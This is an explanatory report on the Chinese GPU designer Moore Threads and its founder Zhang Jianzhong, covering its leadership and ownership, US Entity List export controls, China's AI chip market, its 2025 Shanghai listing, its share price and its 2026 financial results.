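# Moore Threads: Zhang Jianzhong and China's effort to build its own GPUs

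## Who founded, runs and controls Moore Threads

Moore Threads Technology Co., Ltd. (摩尔线程) is a Beijing company that designs graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run most artificial intelligence models. Zhang Jianzhong, previously head of the American chip company Nvidia in China, founded it in 2020 and is still its chairman and chief executive. The US government added Moore Threads to the Entity List, a trade blacklist, in October 2023. In December 2025 the company listed its shares on the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies. Its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026), gives revenue of 1.51 billion yuan for 2025 and a staff of 1,274, 1,009 of them in research and development.

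### GPUs, foundries and CUDA

A computer's central processor works through a few demanding tasks at a time, while a GPU has thousands of simpler units that do the same kind of calculation side by side. Engineers first built GPUs for graphics, which requires working out the colour of millions of pixels at once. The design also suits neural networks, which mostly multiply large grids of numbers, because a GPU can compute many cells of the result at once. Moore Threads sells what it calls a full-function GPU, a single chip design for AI, graphics, scientific and physical simulation, and video.

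Training a large AI model takes many of these chips. By a common rule of thumb, training requires about six operations per parameter (the numbers that training adjusts) for every fragment of text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion fragments of training text therefore needs about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. The MTT S5000, Moore Threads' main data-centre card, has a peak rate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, so a single card would need about 190 years. Ten thousand cards working together with no loss of speed would need a week. The model also wouldn't fit on one card, because it takes up 100 gigabytes at one byte per parameter and the S5000 has 80. The largest developers use many more chips. *关于摩尔线程智能科技（北京）股份有限公司首次公开发行股票并在科创板上市之发行保荐书* (2025), the letter with which the bank CITIC Securities (中信证券) sponsored the Shanghai listing, gives the example of Grok 3, a model from Elon Musk's xAI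 that was trained on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs.

Moore Threads is fabless, meaning it designs its GPUs but does not make them. Its engineers set the specification, design and check the circuits, and send the finished layout to a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry reproduces the layout on silicon wafers, and other contractors package the chips, test them and mount them on boards. If the first chips made from a new design do not work, the engineers have to find the fault, change the design and send it to the foundry again. Being fabless spares a young company the cost of a factory, but Moore Threads would have nothing to sell if no foundry took its orders, which is why a trade blacklist matters so much to it.

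The other dependence is customers' reliance on CUDA, the software platform for programming GPUs that Nvidia launched in 2006. CUDA programs use Nvidia's libraries for common operations, and Nvidia's compiler turns the programs into instructions for Nvidia's chips. Moving a program to another maker's GPU means translating the code, replacing the libraries, and checking that the results are still correct and the speed is still acceptable. A buyer with years of CUDA programs may find this more expensive than paying extra for Nvidia's hardware. CITIC Securities estimated that CUDA had millions of developers, and thought that newcomers compatible with CUDA had the best chance of growing quickly.

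Moore Threads has its own platform, MUSA, which covers both the architecture of its chips and the software built on it. The company counts more than 450,000 people in its training programme, but that figure includes learners as well as working developers.

### From Nvidia's China office to a start-up

Zhang studied at Nanjing University of Science and Technology and took a master's degree at the metallurgy ministry's automation institute, according to the Chongqing business newspaper 重庆商报 (2025). He began work in 1990 as a researcher in metallurgical automation, as Li, Yeung and Pacheco (2025), in *Ex-Nvidia manager is billionaire after blockbuster China IPO*, reported. Then he moved into the computer trade. He was a product general manager at Hewlett-Packard in China until 2001, and ran Dell's business with global customers there until March 2006. In April 2006 he joined Nvidia, where he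 became a global vice-president and general manager for Greater China. He left in September 2020, after a little over 14 years. (Li and colleagues give 15; the company's own dates support the lower figure.)

These were commercial posts, which typically cover sales, partners and market growth, and nothing in Zhang's published career suggests that he designed GPUs at Nvidia. He knew the Chinese customers and had seen from inside how Nvidia won developers over to its platform. Li and colleagues also credit his Nvidia experience with bringing in billions of yuan in funding within a year of the founding. He needed other people for chip architecture, circuit design and compilers.

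Moore Threads was legally registered on 11 June 2020, while Zhang was still at Nvidia. It began operating in October, the month after he left, and says he has taken part in its management since then.

Zhang explained his motive in *对话摩尔线程张建中* (吴, 2026), an interview with China News Service. He said that China imported most of its high-end GPUs, hardly any Chinese company worked on them, and experienced engineers were scarce. If nobody took the first step, he said, China might stay out of the field for a long time, and solving this problem mattered more to him than seizing an opportunity. He was speaking six years later, to a state news agency, as chairman of a listed company. There was certainly an opportunity too, and he could have had both motives. Chinese GPU sales grew from 38.5 billion yuan in 2020 to 163.8 billion in 2024, according to figures from the consultancy Frost & Sullivan that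 CITIC Securities used in its letter.

Accounts differ on how long Moore Threads took to produce its first GPU. The Chongqing newspaper reported less than 300 days. Zhang says it took 18 months from the start of operations, which fits the company's announcement of its first products in March 2022.

### The people around Zhang

The table gives the management as Moore Threads reported it in April 2026.

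| Name | Post | Earlier work |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Jianzhong | Chairman and general manager | Head of Nvidia in Greater China; Dell; Hewlett-Packard |
| Zhang Yubo | Co-founder, director, deputy general manager | GPU architect at Nvidia, 2013–2017; engineer at the self-driving company Pony AI |
| Zhou Yuan | Co-founder, director | Senior director for market ecosystem at Nvidia, 2004–2020 |
| Wang Dong | Co-founder, deputy general manager | Sales director at Nvidia, 2007–2019 |
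| Yang Shangshan | Deputy general manager; head of software development | GPU architect at Nvidia, 2012–2020 |
| Chang Yubao | Deputy general manager; head of chip verification | Technical support manager at Cadence, a maker of chip-design software |
| Song Xuejun | Deputy general manager; head of strategic cooperation | Senior sales manager at Nvidia, 2004–2011 |
| Xue Yansong | Finance chief and board secretary | Finance posts at Whirlpool and Sony Ericsson in China |
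| Ma Fengxiang | Head of chip development | Chip designer at Vimicro; director of chip development at Horizon Robotics |
| Wang Hua | Head of cloud computing and AI | Cloud-network specialist at Huawei; technology chief at Sangfor |

Six of the ten worked at Nvidia, which is usually why the company is called an Nvidia offshoot. But four of those six worked there in sales or market development. The other two, Zhang Yubo and Yang Shangshan, were GPU architects, and Yang now runs software. The heads of chip development and chip verification never worked at Nvidia. Ma came from two Chinese chip design companies, and Chang started at one of them, Vimicro, before moving to Cadence. The leadership therefore brought from Nvidia more knowledge of selling GPUs than of designing them. The annual report gives career histories only for the leadership, so it doesn't show how many of the thousand or so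 research staff used to work at Nvidia.

Zhang Jianzhong, Zhang Yubo and Zhou hold three of the board's seven seats. Zhou's has been an employee seat since 2025, so staff representatives elect her instead of shareholders. Wang Yue, a director since 2021, was a managing director at Guosheng Capital, a state-backed Shanghai investor, until late 2024. The other three are independent directors, all professors: Fang Qiaoling, an accountant at Ocean University of China, and the computer scientists Wu Yongwei of Tsinghua and Wang Guoping of Peking University, who both joined the board in March 2025.

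The founders are one vote short of a majority on the board, but no director recorded an objection at any of its twelve meetings in 2025. The three founders are the only members of the board's strategy committee. Like many private Chinese companies, Moore Threads has a Communist Party branch, which has 40 full members. The branch's published duties are study, recruitment and encouraging members to take on hard technical work, and there is no sign that it holds a formal vote on business decisions.

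### Early backers

Moore Threads held six funding rounds in four years, by the Chongqing newspaper's count, and drew on both private and public money from early on. Private investors included the Chinese arm of the American venture firm Sequoia, the venture firm GGV, and two of China's largest internet companies, Tencent and ByteDance. State-linked investors included Shenzhen Capital Group, which the Shenzhen city government controls, Guosheng Capital, and a fund of the state telecoms operator China Mobile. A fund from Zhongguancun Science City, the technology district in Beijing's Haidian, also invested.

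State-linked investors own shares in Moore Threads and have a connection to one board seat through Wang Yue, but according to the company's filings, they do not control it. Chinese listing documents must name a company's "actual controller", the person who can direct it through shares or by agreement, and Moore Threads' filings name Zhang.

### How Zhang controls the company

Zhang's own shares would not be enough to control Moore Threads. At the end of September 2026 he held 44.2 million, or 9.41% of the company, according to 卜 (2026), in *摩尔线程Q3营收同比增长1773.9%，归母净利润4926万元扭亏为盈*. The largest shareholder, with 12.38%, was Nanjing Shen'ao, a partnership whose managing partner is Zhou Yuan. Zhang has signed an agreement to act in concert with Nanjing Shen'ao and another partnership, Hangzhou Hua'ao, which held 5.73%. The three vote as one and together hold 27.52%.

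Hangzhou Hua'ao is also one of three partnerships through which employees own shares, along with Hangzhou Jing'ao and Hangzhou Zhong'ao. The employees have the financial interest, but Zhang acts for all three partnerships as managing partner. At the end of 2025, 711 employees together held 43.0 million shares, or 9.15% of the company. If those are the shares in the three partnerships, the full sum is 30.94%, made up of 9.41% for Zhang, 12.38% for Nanjing Shen'ao and 9.15% for the employees. 卜 also estimated a total above 30%.

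How much Zhang can decide with his 30.94% of the votes depends on turnout at shareholders' meetings. Moore Threads reported no special governance arrangements, so each share carries one vote. Under China's Company Law, an ordinary resolution, such as electing a director, needs more than half of the votes present. A merger, a change to the company's articles or a capital increase needs two-thirds. Zhang can therefore pass an ordinary resolution alone if holders of less than about 62% of the shares attend. He can pass one of the larger decisions alone only if turnout is below about 46%, but he can block one unless turnout reaches about 93%, which is hard to imagine in a company with 40,770 shareholders. He must abstain where he has a personal interest in the transaction.

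So Zhang has close to a veto over the company's structure and strong influence over the choice of directors, but not outright control. His position also depends on Zhou, because she manages Nanjing Shen'ao, the partnership whose votes he controls by agreement. Without those votes, his share of the total would fall to 18.56%.

Zhang and the four partnerships have promised not to part with the shares they held before the listing for 36 months after it, until December 2028, but new share issues can still reduce their combined stake. Before the Shanghai listing they held about 36.4% of 400 million shares, and the 70 million shares the company then issued reduced that to 30.9%. Moore Threads has since drafted new articles of association for a second listing, in Hong Kong, which would add more shares. 摩尔线程's *《公司章程（草案）》修订对照表* (2026), the August comparison of the old and new wording, leaves the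 number of new shares blank. The Hong Kong newspaper The Standard reported a confidential filing the following month. If the new shares made up a tenth of the enlarged total, Zhang's bloc would shrink to 27.8%, and he could pass an ordinary resolution alone only if turnout was below about 56%.

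## How the US Entity List restricts the company

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, put Moore Threads on the Entity List on 17 October 2023. *Entity List Additions* (2023), the BIS notice in the Federal Register, covers thirteen Chinese companies. Three are Moore Threads companies, in Beijing, Chengdu and Shanghai, and the Beijing entry gives eight addresses in six cities. Seven carry the name of Biren, a GPU designer based in Shanghai. The other three are Light Cloud (Hangzhou), Superburning Semiconductor (Nanjing) and Suzhou Xinyan Holdings.

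BIS listed all thirteen entities because they develop advanced computing chips, which it said can provide AI for weapons of mass destruction, advanced weapons systems and high-tech surveillance. In the notice, BIS doesn't accuse Moore Threads of selling to the Chinese military or breaking a US rule, and the legal test doesn't require it to. BIS needs only reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that a company poses a significant risk of becoming involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The listing reflected a wider concern about "military-civil fusion", China's policy of having civilian industry and the armed forces share technology. According to *In Three New Rules, BIS Continues Efforts to Reshape Global Semiconductor Supply*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, BIS aimed its October 2023 rules at that policy and at China's use of AI to modernise its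 military.

Anyone who supplies the listed companies needs a licence for every item subject to US export rules. BIS normally refuses applications because it reviews them under a presumption of denial. The entry also carries "footnote 4", which triggers a foreign direct product rule that extends the controls to goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. Getting off the list is harder than getting on it because the government committee in charge adds a company by majority vote but removes one only by unanimous vote.

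### A chip order at a foreign foundry

Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, US rules can apply to chips that never enter the United States and contain no American parts. For example, GPU wafers made for Moore Threads at a Taiwanese foundry that uses American etching machines would be covered if they met two conditions.

The wafers meet the first test, on production, if they are the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if the plant or a major component of it is such a product. The American etching machines satisfy this test. The wafers meet the second test, on the customer, if the foundry knows that a footnote 4 company is the buyer or end user, or that they will go into something such a company has ordered. Moore Threads is the buyer here, so the foundry must apply for a US licence before it ships, and the application would probably be refused.

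Moore Threads may need a separate licence to export the design files, because BIS also controls technology for making an advanced chip if a Chinese company developed it with specified US software.

Moore Threads would have trouble getting its best chips made abroad even if it were not on the Entity List, because a separate rule covers all chips above certain performance levels. BIS scores a chip by multiplying its peak rate, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each number it handles. If the MTT S5000 reaches 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, it scores 8,000, and the strictest controls begin at 4,800. The Entity List extends the restrictions to the company's weaker products. BIS's summary of its rules describes the goods covered by footnote 4 as any item made with the specified US technology, so a modest desktop graphics card needs a licence too.

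Ordering through another company can work only if the foundry doesn't know who the chips are for, but foundries do not always know. In 2024 analysts found a chip made by Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest foundry, inside an AI accelerator from the blacklisted company Huawei. BIS tightened its due diligence rules in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. Foundries must now presume that certain logic chips made on 16- or 14-nanometre and newer processes are advanced data-centre chips, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explained in *BIS Implements Additional Due Diligence Measures*.

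A further rule, in force since 19 November 2026, stops foundries from relying on a customer's own specifications to overcome that presumption, according to Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*. The rule aims to stop Chinese companies from obtaining chips through shell companies in third countries, according to the Korean newspaper report *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026). TSMC is halting some Chinese orders at 16 nanometres and below unless the customer has a US licence, according to unnamed sources in *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (The Straits Times, 2026). Most Chinese designers will have to use TSMC's older 28- and 40-nanometre processes. Moore Threads had already lost direct access in 2023, so the new rule mainly closes its indirect routes.

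BIS has also tried to extend the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed firms, which would cover Moore Threads' subsidiaries that are not named on the list. It suspended that rule until 9 November 2026 and may extend the suspension (BIS, 2025). The ownership rule would make little difference to chip orders, because the footnote 4 rule already covers an unlisted buyer's order if the foundry knows that a listed company will receive the chips.

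### Design software, memory and Chinese foundries

Chip designers rely heavily on software from two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys. US software is subject to the export rules wherever it is, so either company would need a licence to sell Moore Threads a new program or an update, and would probably not get one. Moore Threads may still have programs it installed before October 2023, but these become less useful over time because a new manufacturing process usually needs newer versions.

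High-bandwidth memory is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor, which lets a GPU read a model's parameters much faster. The main suppliers are SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Micron's American-made memory falls directly under the rules. The Korean companies use US equipment, so the footnote 4 rule applies if they know their memory will go into a Moore Threads card. In either case, the memory maker would have to apply for a license, which it would again be unlikely to get. The US also restricts sales of this memory to China as a whole, so removing Moore Threads from the Entity List would not by itself restore its supply.

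The licence requirement covers transfers within a country as well as exports, so a Chinese foundry that uses American machines also needs a US licence to deliver wafers to Moore Threads. In practice, the US government has little power over a sale between two companies in China. It can threaten to restrict the foundry's supply of equipment, but it already does this to SMIC, China's largest foundry, which has been on the Entity List since 2020. Huawei is subject to a similar foreign direct product rule but still shipped more than half a million AI accelerators in the first half of 2026, though some may contain chips made before the rules tightened.

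Chinese foundries have limited capacity for advanced chips, partly because US and allied export controls bar them from buying the best manufacturing equipment. Moore Threads has to compete for that capacity with Huawei and every other Chinese designer that cannot use TSMC.

Moore Threads has not publicly named the foundry that makes the S5000. It is usually inferred to be SMIC, which is plausible but only by elimination, since foreign foundries cannot legally take the order and few Chinese ones could fill it. Yicai Global's *Chinese AI Chipmakers Turn to Domestic Suppliers Amid Tighter US Export Controls* reports that three competitors described their supply chains after the November rule. Biren buys manufacturing and packaging from Chinese suppliers, while Iluvatar CoreX and Enflame have several Chinese partners. The article has no statement from Moore Threads about its suppliers.

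### Protest and job cuts

Moore Threads protested strongly when BIS announced the listing, and said it was assessing the effects. On 6 November 2023 Zhang wrote to all staff that there was no "darkest hour" for Chinese GPUs. He also announced job cuts and a reorganisation in the letter, so the listing was hurting the company within three weeks. In its prospectus for the 2025 share sale, the company still described the Entity List as a risk to its supplies and product development.

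China's Ministry of Commerce objected the day after the listing. It accused the United States of stretching the concept of national security, abusing export controls and unilaterally bullying other countries. It also argued that the controls disrupted a highly global industry and cost American chip companies heavily.

The US and Chinese governments disagree about whether possible military use is enough to justify a blacklisting. A GPU that trains a chatbot can also train a system that picks out targets, and the US cannot easily track a chip once it is in China. But by that reasoning almost any capable Chinese GPU designer would qualify for the list, which is what Beijing means when it accuses the US of stretching the concept of national security.

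### Limits on Nvidia's sales

On the day it listed Moore Threads, BIS also tightened restrictions on chip sales to China by Nvidia, Moore Threads' strongest competitor there. Nvidia had designed two slower data-centre chips, the A800 and H800, to comply with the first US controls of 2022. DIGITIMES reported that the new performance limits covered both, along with the L40S and the RTX 4090. Chinese buyers therefore had more reason to consider domestic GPUs just as Moore Threads lost its access to foreign foundries.

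Washington has since relaxed part of this policy. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. The conditions, set out in the Federal Register (2026), include independent testing in the United States, security checks on the recipient and proof that Chinese orders will not reduce American supply. Sales to China also cannot exceed half the volume sold to US customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips are too powerful to qualify.

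Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to import even the Nvidia chips that US rules allow, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China's AI Chip Market, Nvidia's Share Falls* (2026). A Chinese company that wants H200s in December 2026 therefore needs approval from both governments, so an American decision to sell more chips does not automatically take customers away from Chinese makers.

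### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Chinese AI companies could also use Nvidia's best chips by renting them in other countries. BIS already required a licence to supply advanced chips to a Chinese-headquartered company anywhere in the world, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explained in June. But a company that rents computing time never takes delivery of a chip. When BIS (2026) announced the November rule, it said the purpose was to stop customers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on physical shipments.

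A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the limit at 12 million on BIS's performance scale. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them, far fewer than the largest developers use to train a model. The total can include several data centres if they work as one system. Operators that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days from 19 November, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

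Some Chinese customers reacted within days. Moonshot, the developer of the Kimi models, dropped a $150 million contract to rent Blackwell Ultra chips in Indonesia, and Alibaba relied more on its own chips, according to Radar Digital's *TSMC and Samsung restrict chips to China* (2026). Moore Threads could gain customers from such shifts, but the rule also tightens checks on foundries.

### Who has gained from Nvidia's decline

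The research company IDC tracks shipments of AI accelerators, which include data-centre GPUs and other AI chips. Reuters reported its figures for China in the first half of 2026. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) gives the companies' shares, and AdValorem's *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026) gives the total of 2.008 million shipped. AdValorem is an investment firm's website, but its total fits the shipments and percentages for both Nvidia and Huawei. The figures marked "about" in the table are calculated from the rounded shares.

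| Supplier | Accelerators shipped | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 678,000 | 34% |
| Huawei | 572,000 | 28% |
| T-Head (Alibaba) | about 140,000 | 7% |
| Cambricon | about 100,000 | 5% |
| Kunlunxin (Baidu) | about 80,000 | 4% |
| Hygon | about 60,000 | 3% |
| All others | about 380,000 | 19% |

The five Chinese companies in the table have a combined share of 47%. If the six other Chinese makers that IDC tracks hold just over three of the remaining 19 percentage points, the Chinese total is above half. Li (2026) had already reported a Chinese share above half in July, in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. As the title indicates, Nvidia's position is stronger in training the most advanced models than in the number of chips sold.

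Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, argues that US controls have forced Nvidia to give up a $50 billion market to Huawei. He has a commercial interest in looser rules, but shipment figures partly support his claim. Nvidia's shipments fell by 44%, or about 530,000 chips, from a year earlier. Huawei's rose by up to 270,000, and nine of the eleven Chinese makers that IDC tracks shipped more. It is unclear from these figures how much of the shift came from US policy, because Beijing's import approvals also steered buyers toward Chinese chips.

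It is much less clear that Moore Threads gained as much, because the published market shares do not include it. If the reports named the largest suppliers, Moore Threads shipped no more than Hygon's 60,000 or so. In June, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) also predicted that those two companies would gain the most from Nvidia's retreat.

Huang's argument also combines two policies with opposite effects. Limits on Nvidia's sales help every Chinese GPU maker, while an Entity List listing cuts the listed company off from its suppliers. Moore Threads' competitors MetaX and Enflame were not on the list in late 2023, so they could offer TSMC less powerful designs that complied with US limits. Moore Threads did not have that option because its listing covers weak chips as well as strong ones. It would probably have been better off with the limits on Nvidia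 and without its own listing.

The November 2026 rule restricted Nvidia rentals and foundry orders together, so investors had to weigh possible new customers against tighter supply. Shares in Moore Threads, Biren, Iluvatar CoreX and MetaX all fell, and the last three reached their lowest prices since listing. This suggests that investors were more worried about supply than hopeful about new customers, though a few days of trading is weak evidence. An industry analyst told Yicai Global that even GPU makers with enough orders may have to reconsider when, and on what scale, they can secure manufacturing capacity.

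## How the Shanghai listing financed the company

A GPU designer spends heavily for years before it sells much. According to CITIC Securities' letter, Moore Threads lost 5.49 billion yuan between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2025, and spent 4.37 billion on research and development in the same period. Its private and state-linked backers had funded those losses, and the Shanghai listing raised another 8 billion yuan.

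### From registration to the first day of trading

The company began the listing process in November 2024 by registering with the China Securities Regulatory Commission, as Shanghai Daily's *AI unicorn Moore Threads plans IPO amid US sanctions* (2024) reported. Its advisers then spent seven months preparing it for listing, according to TrendForce's *China’s largest STAR Market IPO of 2025, Moore Threads, Goes Public* (2025). The Shanghai Stock Exchange accepted the application on 30 June 2025, and its listing committee approved it on 26 September. The commission registered the offering on 30 October, investors subscribed on 24 November, and trading began on 5 December.

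The STAR Market could take a company with such losses because it admits companies that have never made a profit or still carry accumulated losses, as a PwC guide explains. It gives priority to companies that fit national strategy and own key technologies, according to PwC's later *中国A股市场上市要求摘要* (2024), a summary of Chinese listing rules. Its listing requirements partly replace profit with expected market value, and CITIC Securities warned that the offering would have to stop if investors valued Moore Threads too low. After listing, a company that makes a loss and has annual revenue below 100 million yuan gets a delisting warning. Moore Threads would have failed that test in 2022, when its revenue was 46 million yuan, but by 2024 revenue had reached 438 million.

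The committee approved the application 88 days after the exchange accepted it. According to the newspaper article *估值高达537亿元 摩尔线程靠啥撑？* (2025), no other company that the STAR Market committee had approved in 2025 was approved faster. Niu (2025), in *Sci-Tech Innovation Accelerates Again*, reported for China's state radio that market observers credited the "1+6" reforms, a package of changes to the STAR Market that the regulator had announced 100 days before the approval. The reforms may explain why reviews in general got faster, but they don't explain why this one was the fastest.

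Caixin's *Chinese Chipmaker Moore Threads Gets Fast Track Approval to $1.1 Billion IPO* (2025) noted that the company won approval despite deep losses and US sanctions. The sanctions may well have helped, since they gave Beijing a stronger reason to want well-funded domestic GPU makers. MetaX listed on the same board twelve days after Moore Threads, so Beijing probably favoured the whole industry.

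### The money and the plan for spending it

Moore Threads sold 70 million new shares, or 14.89% of the enlarged company, at 114.28 yuan each. The sale raised 8 billion yuan and valued the company at 53.7 billion. Moore Threads expected to keep 7.576 billion yuan after costs, according to DIGITIMES's *Moore Threads soars fivefold on STAR Market debut*. About 4.83 million accounts applied in the public part of the sale and received 0.036% of the shares they asked for.

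*Moore Threads to Raise USD1.1 Billion in Shanghai IPO* (Dou, 2025) reported that the first plan, in June 2025, assigned about 2.5 billion yuan to the largest project. The company later trimmed its plan, and the four amounts now add up to the net proceeds.

| Purpose | Billion yuan | Share of proceeds |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chip for training and running models | 2.357 | 31% |
| New graphics chip | 2.351 | 31% |
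| New AI system-on-chip | 1.862 | 25% |
| Working capital | 1.006 | 13% |

A system-on-chip combines a GPU, a central processor and other parts on one piece of silicon, for products such as robots and cars. The three chip projects together get 6.57 billion yuan, about five times what Moore Threads spent on research and development in 2025. CITIC Securities expected the projects to reduce profits during development. The company did not need all the money at once. A week after the listing, it planned to put up to 7.5 billion yuan into principal-protected investment products, which it said would not affect the projects.

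### The share price

The shares closed their first day at 600.50 yuan, up 425%, and peaked at 941.08 four trading days later. That evening Moore Threads warned that the price had risen far more than the market and might fall, and that its new products had not yet earned any revenue, the news agency 經濟通 reported. Scarcity probably drove part of the rise. Investors could at first trade only about 6% of the company's shares, because lock-ups temporarily barred the holders of most shares from selling.

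| Date | Price (yuan) | Against offer price | Against first close |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2025, first close | 600.50 | +425% | – |
| 11 December 2025, peak | 941.08 | +723% | +57% |
| 7 September 2026, first release | 415.48 | +264% | −31% |
| 4 December 2026 | 272.57 | +139% | −55% |
| 7 December 2026, second release | 285.05 | +149% | −53% |

By 4 December 2026, 100,000 yuan invested at the offer price had grown to about 239,000 yuan, while the same sum invested at the first day's closing price had shrunk to about 45,000. The allotment rate was 0.036%, so hardly anyone who applied got many shares at the offer price. The earliest backers gained the most. According to *摩尔线程解禁日天量换手* (魏, 2026), a venture fund registered in Pei County, Jiangsu, paid about 1.9 million yuan for its stake in 2020 and still holds 17 million of those shares, worth 4.85 billion yuan on 7 December.

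Moore Threads received 114.28 yuan a share before costs, regardless of these swings. At the first close, the 70 million shares it sold were worth 42 billion yuan, so on paper the company gave up 34 billion to the buyers. It could hardly have raised that much, because the closing price came from trading in a small part of the stock.

### The end of the lock-ups

The first release, on 7 September 2026, freed for sale 25.8 million shares, or 5.5% of the total, which institutions had bought in the offering. Yicai's *Moore Threads Falls by Limit After Chinese GPU Maker’s First Share Unlock* (2026) reported that the price fell by 20%, the most the exchange allows in a day. In *摩尔线程绕不开“解禁潮”* (苏, 2026), a venture investor said that such buyers wanted a quick profit and that their selling had nothing to do with the company's results. Even at the lower price, they could sell for more than three times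 what they had paid.

The release on 7 December was seven times as large. It covered 185.9 million shares, or 39.55% of the company, held by 38 investors from before the listing and nine strategic investors who had bought in the offering. *摩尔线程近四成股本迎解禁* (葛, 2026) reported that the shares open to trading rose from 11.73% of the total to 51.29%. The shares held by Zhang and his partnerships remain locked up.

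Moore Threads had prepared for the date by announcing on 24 November that it would buy back shares worth 500 million to 1 billion yuan within twelve months, at no more than 511 yuan each. At the price of 4 December, even the full 1 billion yuan would buy only about 2% of the 50.7 billion yuan of shares that became free to trade. The buyback also won't permanently reduce the share count, because the company intends to pass the shares to staff.

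Several state-linked shareholders then made supportive statements, which 中新经纬 (2026) obtained from Moore Threads for *摩尔线程解禁前夕传来利好*. The China Mobile fund said it had no plan to sell for now. Five others, including a second-phase state investment fund and the venture arm of China Merchants, said they would keep holding but did not rule out orderly sales that took account of the market. Huishan State Holdings, from the Wuxi district where Moore Threads has set up a research headquarters, praised the company's scarcity value. These are statements of intent, which the holders can change.

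The shares opened more than 8% down on 7 December and touched a record low of 249.23 yuan, then recovered to close 4.6% up. Trading reached 9.9 billion yuan, the most in a day since the listing, but the turnover doesn't show whether the holders whose shares had just become tradable were among the sellers.

### Revenue and profit

Moore Threads' revenue reached 3.289 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, more than double the 1.506 billion for all of 2025. The table breaks this down by quarter. Several figures come from subtracting one published total from another, and the loss for the last quarter of 2025 is based on the range Moore Threads estimated in January.

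| Quarter | Revenue (million yuan) | Net profit (million yuan) |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 83 | −453 |
| October–December 2025 | 721 | −226 to −336 |
| January–March 2026 | 738 | 29 |
| April–June 2026 | 998 | −41 |
| July–September 2026 | 1,552 | 49 |

The company reported revenue growth of 1,774% for the third quarter of 2026. The figure is correct, but it is measured against a quarter in which sales were only 83 million yuan, after averaging 351 million in each of the previous two. The company's five largest customers accounted for more than 80% of revenue in every period that CITIC Securities reviewed, so the timing of one large delivery can greatly change a quarter's revenue, as probably happened here. Revenue roughly doubled between the last quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, which is still very fast and a better measure of the company's growth.

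The profit of 49 million yuan came earlier than planned. Moore Threads had forecast in its prospectus that it would make a profit in 2027 at the earliest, according to 上海证券报's *单季扣非净利润转正 境内外机构加仓国产GPU龙头* (2026). But the forecast was for the company as a whole, and one or two good quarters don't establish that the company has become profitable.

Chinese companies also publish a result that excludes one-off items, such as certain grants and investment gains. On that measure, Moore Threads made 20 million yuan in the third quarter but lost 131 million over the nine months. Its operating costs of 3.37 billion were slightly higher than its revenue, and 卜 found that the nine-month profit of 38 million depended on investment gains and other income. In August the company drew attention to a first-half profit of 84 million yuan, which left out the cost of paying staff in shares. It had lost 12 million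 in that period, or 151 million excluding one-off items, according to *科创板上市八个月后 摩尔线程筹划赴香港IPO* (苗, 2026).

Moore Threads' gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods, also fell, from 61.87% in the first nine months of 2025 to 53.71% in the same period of 2026. The drop came in the second quarter of 2026, when the margin fell to 49.26% from 67.35% in the first. The third-quarter margin works out at about 50%, so the decline has stopped for now. 苏 attributed the decline to more expensive high-bandwidth memory and to deliveries of whole clusters, while 卜 cautioned that the company doesn't publish the margins by product needed to check the cause.

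Passing the higher costs on to customers may be difficult. A private-equity investor told 苏 that Chinese accelerator cards sold for about 100,000 yuan in 2026, and that a card matching Nvidia's H200 would be very poor value at two or three times that price.

### Cash and inventories

The company reported a profit, but its operations used 3.309 billion yuan of cash in nine months, or 44% of the net proceeds from the listing. This can happen because the company pays for chips up front but records their cost only when it sells them. Inventories rose from 1.33 billion yuan at the end of 2025 to 3.363 billion at the end of September. Advance payments to suppliers reached another 2.6 billion yuan (郑, 2026, *摩尔线程第三季度扭亏，季度末存货超过前三季度营收*).

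Moore Threads says it is stocking up to meet growing demand and secure its supply chain, which is sensible for a company on the Entity List. It has also begun to sell some of that stock. Inventories were slightly lower in September than in June, although sales had grown.

The chips could become outdated before customers take them. Inventories are recorded at cost, and goods sold in the third quarter cost about 775 million yuan, so the September stock would last 13 months at that pace. CITIC Securities put the product life of a data-centre GPU at 12 to 24 months. If a better chip forced Moore Threads to write off a tenth of its stock, the loss would be about 336 million yuan, nearly nine times its profit for the nine months. Suppliers paid in advance could also fail to deliver.

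Moore Threads had 5.39 billion yuan in cash at the end of September, down 41% since the start of the year. That would last about 15 months if operations kept using cash at the same rate, though selling inventory faster would extend that time and the buyback would shorten it.

Its competitors are stocking up too. Cambricon held inventories of 11.67 billion yuan at the end of September, more than its nine-month revenue of 9.53 billion, but it can better afford this because it made a profit of 3.72 billion over the period. MetaX expected a profit of 587 to 717 million on estimated revenue of 2.54 to 3.11 billion, which was somewhat lower than Moore Threads' revenue. Of the three, Moore Threads grew fastest in the third quarter but had by far the smallest nine-month profit.

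### Market value and the Hong Kong plan

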